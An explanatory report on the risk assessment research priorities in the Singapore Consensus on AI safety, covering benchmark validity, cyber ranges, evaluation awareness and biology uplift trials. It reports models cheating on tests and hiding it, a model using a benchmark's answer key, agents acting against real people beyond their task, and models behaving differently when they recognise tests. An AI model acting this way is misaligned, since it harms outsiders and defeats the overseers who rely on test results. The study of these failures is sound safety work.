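# Risk assessment research priorities in the Singapore Consensus on AI safety

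## What the Singapore Consensus asks of risk assessment

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), or the *Singapore Consensus*, lists the technical research that its international contributors think AI safety most needs. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks, including language models and agents, which plan and act on a computer with little human oversight. It divides the research into risk assessment, development and control. Risk assessment covers ways to find out how severe and how likely a harm is. Development covers ways to build a system that behaves as intended, and control covers ways to monitor a system in use and intervene when necessary. A second edition followed in July 2026.

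### How the document came about

Eight researchers prepared the first draft: Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of the Montreal institute Mila, Max Tegmark of MIT, and Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. They worked largely from existing material. Their main source was the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence that Bengio chairs and 33 governments back, and they added about a dozen research agendas from companies, government bodies and academics. (Because of this shared parentage, a match between the two documents is weak confirmation of either.)

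The draft went to everyone attending a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries. They commented on it in writing and in person over several rounds. Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI) published its announcement, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), on 8 May. It presents the text as a living document still open to comment.

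The *Singapore Consensus* lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes. They contributed as individuals, so the document does not commit their employers to anything. It leaves out research on AI policy, but stresses that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety.

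### From measurement to decision

Risk assessment begins by estimating the severity and likelihood of each potential harm. The assessor then compares the result with a risk threshold, a level of risk that requires a specific action once reached. Based on that comparison, the developer carries on, adds safeguards, or withholds the model. The Singapore Consensus gives the example of a system found to be capable of substantially helping malicious users with cyberattacks, which a developer or government may consider an unacceptable risk. EU law and the companies' own commitments already require assessments of this kind, so the release of a very expensive model can depend on them.

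Assessors cannot measure a model's risk directly, so they need key risk indicators, which are measurable signs that a threshold is near or has been crossed. Most indicators come from evaluations. An evaluation is any structured test of an AI system's capability (what it can do) or propensity (how often it does it, and under what conditions). A benchmark is a standardised evaluation with a fixed scoring rule.

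Suppose a developer worries that its model will enable novices to carry out serious cyberattacks. The indicator might be the share of a fixed set of hacking tasks that the model completes. The threshold concerns what novices could do to real targets with the model's help, so a score of 60 per cent doesn't by itself show that the model has crossed it. Someone has to argue from the score to the real-world risk, and much of the research on the 2025 list would strengthen that argument.

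### The seven research areas of 2025

The risk assessment part of the 2025 edition has seven headings:

- Audit techniques and benchmarks: researchers should build better standard tests for harmful behaviour, keep them secure enough that developers cannot game them, and turn findings into procedures that different organisations can share.
- Downstream impact assessment and forecasting: researchers should study what AI does to work, privacy, mental health and other parts of life, and forecast harms that have not happened yet.
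- Secure evaluation infrastructure: outside testers need a way to examine a model thoroughly without exposing it to theft, ideally one in which the tester never sees the model's internal parameters and the developer never learns which tests ran.
- System safety assessment: the assessment should take in the organisation and society around a model, since a worrying discovery is more dangerous in a company whose staff have no route for taking it to senior leadership.
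- Metrology, the science of measurement: researchers should make assessments valid, precise and repeatable, which would reduce the need for large safety margins.
- Dangerous capability and propensity assessment: testers should find out what a system can do in fields such as cyberattack, biology, manipulation and AI research, and how readily it does it.
- Loss-of-control risk assessment: researchers should estimate the risk that AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it.

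These headings overlap a good deal. Metrology applies to every other kind of measurement in the list, and assessing the risk of losing control partly means assessing dangerous capabilities, such as whether a system can evade oversight or acquire money and computing power. The Singapore Consensus also calls for attempts to quantify how reliably specific control methods would work, such as having weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones.

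The Singapore Consensus calls for forecasting because of what the International AI Safety Report terms the "evidence dilemma". Early action against an emerging risk may be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. The Consensus recommends techniques used in fields such as nuclear safety and aviation. These include probabilistic risk assessment, scenario planning and the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's reasons, and then revise their ratings.

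### What rivals could gain by sharing

The *Singapore Consensus* marks some research as an "area of mutual interest", meaning that a developer would benefit from sharing the results widely, even with competitors. The model is Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. In risk assessment, examples include warnings and carefully defined thresholds. A company or country that finds that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse has reason to warn others so they can prepare.

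The Singapore Consensus makes an exception for methods of eliciting *more* dangerous capabilities from a system, as opposed to merely testing them, because such methods "could be sensitive to share". Eliciting is hard to separate from testing, since a tester who wants to know the most a model can do must try hard to bring it out. The same section calls for more reliable methods of doing this, so the contributors might want to keep some of the research on their list to themselves.

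The contributors cite Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) for the idea of mutual interest. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, they identified four risks of doing safety research with a rival state. The work might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. Given these risks, they judged shared protocols and verification mechanisms well suited to cooperation, and infrastructure and evaluations harder. Protocols mostly record what all parties already know. Verification mechanisms check claims about a system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Evaluations can require sensitive information. To estimate the threat that AI poses to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which few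 governments would show to a rival.

This supports some of the Singapore examples better than others. The case for sharing thresholds is fairly good, because Bucknall and colleagues count setting thresholds among protocols. The Singapore contributors also cite the study when they list "risk evaluations" as a field for cooperation, but it supports that example less well. Although Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against cooperating on evaluations, their example of current joint testing involves the British and American institutes, which are not rivals. Their assessments are also reasoned judgements, with no record of past AI collaborations to check them against.

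### What changed in 2026

The second edition came out of a conference on 18 and 19 May 2026, again with more than 100 participants, this time from 13 countries. A steering committee of fourteen replaced the committee of eight. The risk assessment part now has five headings: system evaluations, system safety, downstream impact, loss of control, and secure evaluation infrastructure. The system evaluations heading covers benchmarks, audits and dangerous capabilities.

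The 2026 Singapore Consensus no longer has a separate heading for metrology, as the 2025 version did. It keeps the concern that test results fail to carry over to real use, under system evaluations, but drops the discussion of different kinds of validity and a passage on the limits of risk methods from the insurance industry. It also no longer lists precise and repeatable measurement among the aims of the risk assessment part. In a smaller change, it describes assessing propensities as "useful", rather than "necessary", for judging how likely a capability is to cause harm.

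Two new passages cover evaluation awareness and worst-case behaviour. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which had begun to undermine some test results. On worst cases, the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, so evaluations tend to understate the danger. The contributors add that no established method can give high confidence about a model's worst case.

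Incident response also moved between 2025 and 2026, from the part on control to a new fourth part on societal resilience. In 2025, societal resilience was a short section under control, but it now sits at the same level as risk assessment. The contributors attribute the change to the growth in misuse and malfunctions over the year, which they take as proof that prevention alone is insufficient.

The new edition's passage on dangerous capabilities omits the exception for methods that bring out more dangerous capabilities. The executive summary instead has a looser reservation, that research on managing AI's risks is often of mutual interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. That wording would protect a company's trade secrets, but it is less clear whether it would cover a technique that is dangerous in the wrong hands and has no commercial value.

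### What kind of consensus

The organisers, the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), give two aims on their page *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*: to identify and prioritise research areas, and to demonstrate "substantial consensus" around them. The published account of the process mentions no vote, scoring or rule for handling objections. A committee wrote a draft, participants commented, and the writers revised the text until it contained what they considered points of broad agreement. At most, a topic's presence in the text shows that few participants objected strongly to including it.

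People can also agree that a topic deserves study while disagreeing deeply about the topic itself. According to the International AI Safety Report, as quoted in the 2025 edition, experts broadly agreed that the AI of the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, but they differed greatly about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 can both want a better estimate, and the contributors offer the disagreement as a reason for the research. The word "consensus" therefore does not mean that scientists expect loss of control. The 2026 edition omits the quotation and refers to "credible fears" about autonomous agents spreading online, though it repeats that current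 capabilities are insufficient for a loss of control.

The agreement also does not cover which research matters most, and the 2025 list leaves its seven areas unranked. The 2026 edition singles out some research as especially urgent, but according to its conclusion, not all contributors agree on how best to prioritise. An unranked list is easy to endorse because it places no one's field last, but it is less useful to a funder who cannot pay for everything.

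Outside comment on the document is scarce. A favourable article on the OECD.AI website, *Strengthening global AI Safety*, presents it as a globally aligned research roadmap, but its writers identify themselves as representatives of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Two of the five writing coordinators for the 2025 edition were officials of that agency, so the article is best read as the organisers' own account. The nearest thing to published criticism is a remark in *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) that the Singapore document is one of several good overviews of the field, none of which attempts to rank research directions.

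O'Brien and colleagues attempted their own ranking of research areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of the 515 researchers they invited rated the areas they knew from a list of 105. The respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance (whether solving it would significantly reduce the risk of more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage) and for tractability (whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress). O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two averages. Forecasting how new capabilities emerge as models grow came first with 21.25 out of 25, followed by evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and then evaluations of deception and related behaviour.

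The exact order is not very reliable, because only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area. All three gave it a 5, and if one of them had given it a 3, it would have fallen to sixth place. Results with more raters are more reliable. Fourteen people rated the importance of evaluation methodology, which is close to what the 2025 edition called metrology. Their ratings averaged a little over 4 and were among the most uniform in the survey, so it is somewhat odd that this subject lost its heading in 2026. Too few respondents rated auditing mechanisms for that area to be ranked.

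Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, measured agreement more formally, though about risks rather than research. They used the Delphi method, which the Singapore contributors recommend but did not apply to their own list. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts three rounds of questions on 24 risks. For ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk, they defined consensus in advance as 90 per cent of answers within one point of the median. The experts often met that standard for ratings at the top of the scale but seldom for ratings in the middle.

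When Saeri and colleagues asked the same experts to pick the three risks that worried them most, their answers varied widely. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on 26.8 per cent of lists, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected for each risk if experts had picked at random. Experts might well have been similarly divided if they had to choose among the Singapore research areas.

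## Tests run on the models themselves

Most key risk indicators come from tests that researchers run directly on a model, without human subjects or records of real use. According to the 2025 edition of *The Singapore Consensus*, such tests generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Two laboratories measuring the same thing may use different questions and scoring rules, and a laboratory that repeats its own test may get a different number. Metrology deals with these faults, and with the more basic problem of tests that give repeatable results but measure the wrong thing.

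### Three kinds of validity

The 2025 edition names three kinds of validity that AI tests often lack. Internal validity means that a score reflects the model's capability and not some artefact of the test. In March 2026 Anthropic reported a failure of this kind on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) opens with this example. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the oddly specific questions that it was probably taking a benchmark, worked out which one, found the answer key and used it. A correct answer obtained this way is poor evidence of how well the model would research a question with no answer key.

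External validity means that a result carries over to real use. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Bean, Kearns and colleagues point out in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) that because AIME bans calculators, its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is named after. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, includes questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The right answer is that the text gives no way to tell. A model that answers "John" may be reproducing a stereotype or just reasoning badly, and its accuracy score does not show which.

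Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for such problems. About 78 per cent of the papers defined the concept they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and alignment benchmarks often relied on contested notions such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in the rest a reader cannot tell whether a small gap between two models is more than noise. These percentages are approximate, because agreement between two experts coding the same paper was moderate, at 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

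### Whether safety benchmarks agree with one another

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 56 benchmarks, 39 of safety and 17 of capability, measure what they are supposed to. The researchers ran 53 models on the benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by intended concept, such as bias, reasoning, or refusal of harmful requests. For every pair of benchmarks, they calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rank the models identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If the labels are right, two benchmarks of bias should agree closely with each other and less closely with a benchmark of reasoning.

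Desai and colleagues dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis, leaving 48. On four of the eight, the middling models scored almost as well as the best. On the other four, the rankings differed sharply from those in an earlier large study, apparently because of how the models formatted their answers.

Scores on the capability benchmarks for reasoning correlated with one another, as they should, but they correlated about as well with scores on the knowledge benchmarks, so both sets may measure a single general ability. Kearns (2025) found something similar in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Kearns applied a statistical method that psychologists use to extract a few underlying abilities from many test scores, and the dominant "ability" in language models looked like a proxy for model size.

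The safety benchmarks did worse. Among benchmarks of refusal, bias, and detecting unsafe content, correlations between tests of the same concept were often close to zero or negative, so a model that ranks among the least biased on one test may rank among the most biased on another. But over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model wrongly turns down harmless requests, behaved much as their designers expected. The models that were best at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on them.

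Desai and colleagues then compared how much sharing a concept and sharing a scoring format each lead two benchmarks to rank models alike. The formats were multiple choice, free answers checked against a fixed solution, and free answers graded by another language model. In a regression that included both factors, the coefficient was 0.275 for shared format and 0.138 for shared concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. Two safety tests can therefore agree largely because they are scored the same way.

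As its gym question would suggest, BBQ's accuracy score correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model, so a developer could show progress on bias just by improving its model's reasoning.

Desai and colleagues suggest that a concept such as bias may have several dimensions that vary independently, so two good tests of different dimensions need not agree. They compare this with the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not go together. They do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly built. The pattern held when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, but they covered only single-turn tests, in which the model answers one prompt, so their results may not extend to agents. Even if their explanation is right,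 a risk threshold phrased in terms of "bias" or "refusal" means little until someone specifies which dimension and which test it refers to.

### How much a clean result proves

A test that brings out a harmful behaviour proves that the system is capable of it, but failing to bring it out proves much less, because the tester may have used the wrong prompt, allowed too little time, or left out a tool the model needed. The 2026 edition therefore warns that test results give only a lower bound, and cites GPT-4o as an example. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed that the model flattered users so readily that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

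Elicitation narrows the gap between the highest score testers observe and the highest the model could reach. Testers can try many prompts, supply tools, give the model more attempts, or train it further on the task. They can also test a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Each of these may help, but testers cannot be sure they have found the true maximum, because a better prompt or tool might still raise the score.

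A test record with no failures can rule out little, even for ordinary failures that nobody is trying to provoke. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.003. The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent, which allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

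Even this bound holds only if the trials resemble real use. A thousand variations on twenty prompts provide far less information than a thousand separate situations. Malicious users search for a request that works and then repeat it, so a low average failure rate offers little reassurance about them.

### Testing for a dangerous capability: cyberattack

Cyber evaluations are one example of elicitation in practice. Many take place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model can attack without harming anyone. The testers give the model a goal and a set of tools, let it work alone, and record how far it gets. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small and weakly defended company network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The institute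 then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre.

The hardest range so far is Zero Energy. It imitates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no way in, so a model has to find an unintended weakness. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, as EconoTimes noted in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

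Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of capability, because the same kind of calculation as above gives a true success rate on this range of more than about 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Twelve failures in twelve runs would be weaker evidence of safety, because the true success rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, and an attacker who can afford many attempts needs only one to work. Attempts are also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

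That estimate comes from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), which also sets out the limits of the result. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, the simulated company had no security team watching for intruders, and an error in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Testing without safeguards makes sense if the aim is to learn what they must prevent, but the result does not show what a member of the public could do with the released model. The lack of defenders weakens the test's external validity and the head start weakens its internal validity, but neither makes the result negligible. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

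*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". When a model solves a range every time, testers can still compare speed and cost, but the pass rate can no longer show improvement. They then need a harder range to measure how much more dangerous the next model is.

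Cheating can also distort cyber scores. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the institute caught all five leading models it checked cheating in its cyber tests, and that most did not admit it when questioned. Testers therefore have to examine how a model reached its result before they count it as a success.

Realistic tests can put outsiders at risk. The AI Security Institute gave agents internet access during one cyber evaluation so they would have a real attacker's tools. In a few runs, the agents used it to take sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing at the end of September, after restricting internet access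 and starting to monitor runs in real time. The restrictions protect outsiders but also deny the model resources an attacker would have, so the new tests may understate what it could do.

### Why propensities are harder to measure

One success can show that a model is capable of something, but its propensity to do it is a rate that depends on the situations tested. To estimate how often an agent would deceive its user, a tester needs a sample of situations like those the agent will meet, and nobody has a complete list of these. The most serious behaviours may also be rare, and 1,000 trials in which a behaviour never appears would not rule it out.

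Small changes in a prompt's wording can change how often models comply with harmful requests. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the same harmful requests in several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2 per cent when they were told that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2 per cent when they were told that the situation was real. The second drop shows that models do not simply behave better whenever they are told of a test. The results also depended on the scoring method. When a language model judged the responses, 21 of 140 combinations of model and framing showed a significant effect, but a simple keyword search found only one.

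Evaluation awareness is a further problem. If a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, the measured rate describes only its behaviour in tests. The safety organisation Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and the model frequently remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its results could not provide reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was.

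### Measuring evaluation awareness

Counting such remarks is unreliable because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) instead asked twelve models to judge whether transcripts came from tests. The 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, included chats and longer coding sessions. Each judge answered up to five questions about a transcript. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each judge from a pool of twenty, because questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another. A transcript's score was the share of "test" answers.

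The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a judge gives a higher score to a randomly chosen test transcript than to a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination would give 1. The judges' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model in each company's family of closed models did best, so models released since then may do better.

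Li and colleagues also found a flaw that could have affected earlier studies. The transcripts of real use came from several different models, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in its scores, when it should have explained none. Every judge tended to rate transcripts by Claude models as more like real use. The effect was large enough to change which judge appeared most aware, so Li and colleagues recommend using transcripts from models in the judge's own family, or a statistical correction if that isn't possible.

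EvalDetectBench measures how well a model can recognise a test when asked. It does not measure how often a model considers the question unprompted, or whether it acts on the answer. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on unprompted recognition, but they did not test whether the models answered honestly, which the bound depends on. Their real transcripts also come from public sources, which may differ from a company's traffic.

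Other evidence comes closer to showing that models recognise tests unprompted. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity on about 26 per cent of problems from a software engineering benchmark and 16 per cent of those in a destructive coding test, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations. They also cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. These experiments are the best reason to think that awareness of being tested changes test results and is not merely correlated with them.

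Some apparent evaluation awareness seems to be only a response to formatting. Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which benchmark-style formatting appeared equally in tests and in ordinary requests, and several models that had seemed to recognise tests fell to about chance. Measures of evaluation awareness therefore have a construct validity problem of their own. Nayan and colleagues found that only 1 of 15 correlations across their different measures was significant.

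Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score cannot reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests and in real use, so running more tests of the same kind does not solve the problem. Over an equal mix of test-like and real situations, a model that behaves well in all the test-like ones and none of the real ones has the same average as a model that behaves well half the time in both. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of test cases, the acceptable limit is 10 per cent, and scheming is 20 percentage points more common in real use. The model passes the test but schemes in 25 per cent of real cases. To detect such a gap, testers have to present the same tasks under test-like and realistic conditions and compare the results. This is impossible for some tasks because they exist only as tests.

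### Agents, and many agents together

An agent's success can depend on its tools, its memory and the software that connects it to the outside world, as well as on the underlying model. The 2026 edition therefore calls for evaluation reports to document the version of the system, its environment and interactions, the task, the elicitation procedure and the criteria for success. Reports should also state the assumptions that link the observed behaviour to a risk. Without these details, another laboratory cannot repeat the test, and a reader cannot tell whether a low score is due to a weak model or a poor set-up.

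Evaluations need carefully chosen criteria for success. Singapore AISI and its Korean counterpart jointly tested whether agents could do routine work without leaking sensitive data. They used 12 realistic tasks from areas such as customer service and office productivity, and found that an agent could complete its task and still mishandle the data. An evaluation that scored only the finished work would have counted those runs as successes. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate how often this would happen across all the work that companies now give to agents.

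Testing one agent at a time also misses failures that arise between agents. If each agent in a chain of twenty handles its step correctly 99 per cent of the time, and errors are independent and uncorrected, the whole chain works only about 82 per cent of the time. Real systems may do better, because agents can catch one another's mistakes, or worse, because agents built on the same model may share a blind spot and fail together. The 2026 edition adds feedback loops and cascades, in which one agent's error spreads to others and grows. Testing for these requires running the agents together in a realistic environment, which is difficult when they belong to competing companies that do not want to expose their systems to one another.

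## Trials with people and records of real use

The Singapore Consensus asks for field tests that measure a system's effects on people, because tests run on a model alone leave out the people who would use it. For example, a high score on biology questions does not show that an untrained person could act on the answers, and an hour of test conversations cannot show how a year of use affects someone's mental health. As in clinical drug trials, researchers would start with small, controlled tests and expand them step by step to real-world settings, where unexpected side effects may appear.

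For risks of misuse, the Consensus recommends uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes human uplift studies from randomised controlled trials, though many researchers use the terms interchangeably. In a randomised trial, participants are assigned at random to work with or without the AI, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the AI. Researchers using this design also don't have to assume that the AI helps.

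Researchers have done more work of this kind on whether AI helps novices with hazardous biology than on most other questions. They have tested this with a benchmark, with people at computers and with people in a laboratory, and the results differ considerably.

### From a virology exam to the laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers practical problems that virologists run into in the laboratory. Each question lists at least four statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones, so a random guess succeeds at most one time in sixteen. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But experts wrote the questions in technical language and described the problem for the model. A novice would first have to work out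 what had gone wrong and what to ask.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave problems from eight benchmarks, including the virology test, to 57 novices who had little or no experience of biological experiments. Participants worked entirely on a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. In one condition they had only the internet, and in the other they could also use several leading models from mid-2025.

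Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent among novices without AI to a little over 17 per cent among those with it, or roughly three and a half times. The odds of being right, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, were 4.16 times as high with AI (odds ratio, 95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7 per cent, novices without it 5.1 per cent, and experts without it 22.2 per cent.

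On most of the benchmarks, though, the best model working alone beat the novices with AI help. On a molecular biology test, it scored 49 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the novices. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, but that result is doubtful because a few participants found its questions posted in full online. AI gave no advantage on a long virology design task, perhaps because every participant received the key scientific paper at the start.

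Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure counts participants who gave no indication of difficulty in what they wrote, which is weaker evidence than asking each of them directly.

The third study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. It had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. Earlier trials of that kind had only 8 or 10, according to the comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked without instruction,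 using low-risk materials, on five tasks, three of which together model how a virus is made. The AI models ran without their safety filters, and the scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. If AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about 76 per cent of the time (P = 0.759), so the main result gives no sign of uplift. Other measures tended to favour the AI group, which had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

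Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a moderate hindrance to well over a doubling. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, which they registered in advance.

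### Why the results differ

Chance may account for part of the gap. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8 per cent. Still, chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the pooled estimate makes an effect larger than 2.62 unlikely, and accuracy in the computer-based study rose by more than that.

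Laboratory work also requires hands-on skill, much of which is tacit knowledge that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show the physical technique. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the two trials together suggest that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

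But the task-by-task results do not fit this account very well. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, but both groups did better than expected, and AI seemed to help most with this task (69 per cent against 55). The AI group did slightly worse than the other group at assembling DNA, which involves a good deal of computer analysis.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials for the DNA task and only 12 of them had succeeded, which suggested that poor laboratory skills were the problem. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those. Only 29 had both the right materials and a workable method, and 41 per cent of them succeeded,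 about double the rate in the original analysis. The models had often given bad advice on a step that involved no laboratory work. The 29 may also have been the more able participants, though, so the others might not have done as well with better advice.

This matters for risk because language models give bad advice less often as they improve, but better models may do little to help users who lack hands-on practice, at least while the models communicate mainly in text.

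How people used the models was also an obstacle. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, although all had received four hours of training in using AI. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for Hong and colleagues to check. A novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and using a model more does not necessarily fix that. The computer-based study suggests the same problem, since its participants often did worse than the models they consulted.

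Both trials therefore measured a combination of model and user. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR, warns that such trials may underestimate what a model can do in the real world, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it and others may later build tools that make it easier to use. A determined attacker might also practise for longer than eight weeks.

### How long a trial result lasts

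The laboratory trial began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and four new frontier models came out while it ran. If the original models had clearly helped novices, better ones with the same access should help at least as much, so that finding would have stayed fairly reliable. But the trial found no clear effect, and that result can't be assumed to hold once models improve. The internet group's result will stay useful longest, because later trials can use its 6.6 per cent as a baseline.

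No comparable laboratory trial with late-2026 models seems to have appeared yet, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back and cope better with badly written prompts, so a new trial could well find more uplift. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to bear on real-world risk.

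The newest models still have trouble directing laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next step. A one-sentence hint often brought out the knowledge they needed, so their weakness may be judgement, which a knowledgeable user could supply. However, the criteria are based on what each laboratory decided, so an agent with a different good idea would lose marks.

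Repeating the human trial would answer more questions, but the first one took four people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, which the METR essay describes as comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks, so money is less of an obstacle than staff. The essay proposes running such trials about twice a year and relying on benchmarks in between. That would work for a model whose developer can tighten its safeguards after release, but not for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

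### Novices or experts

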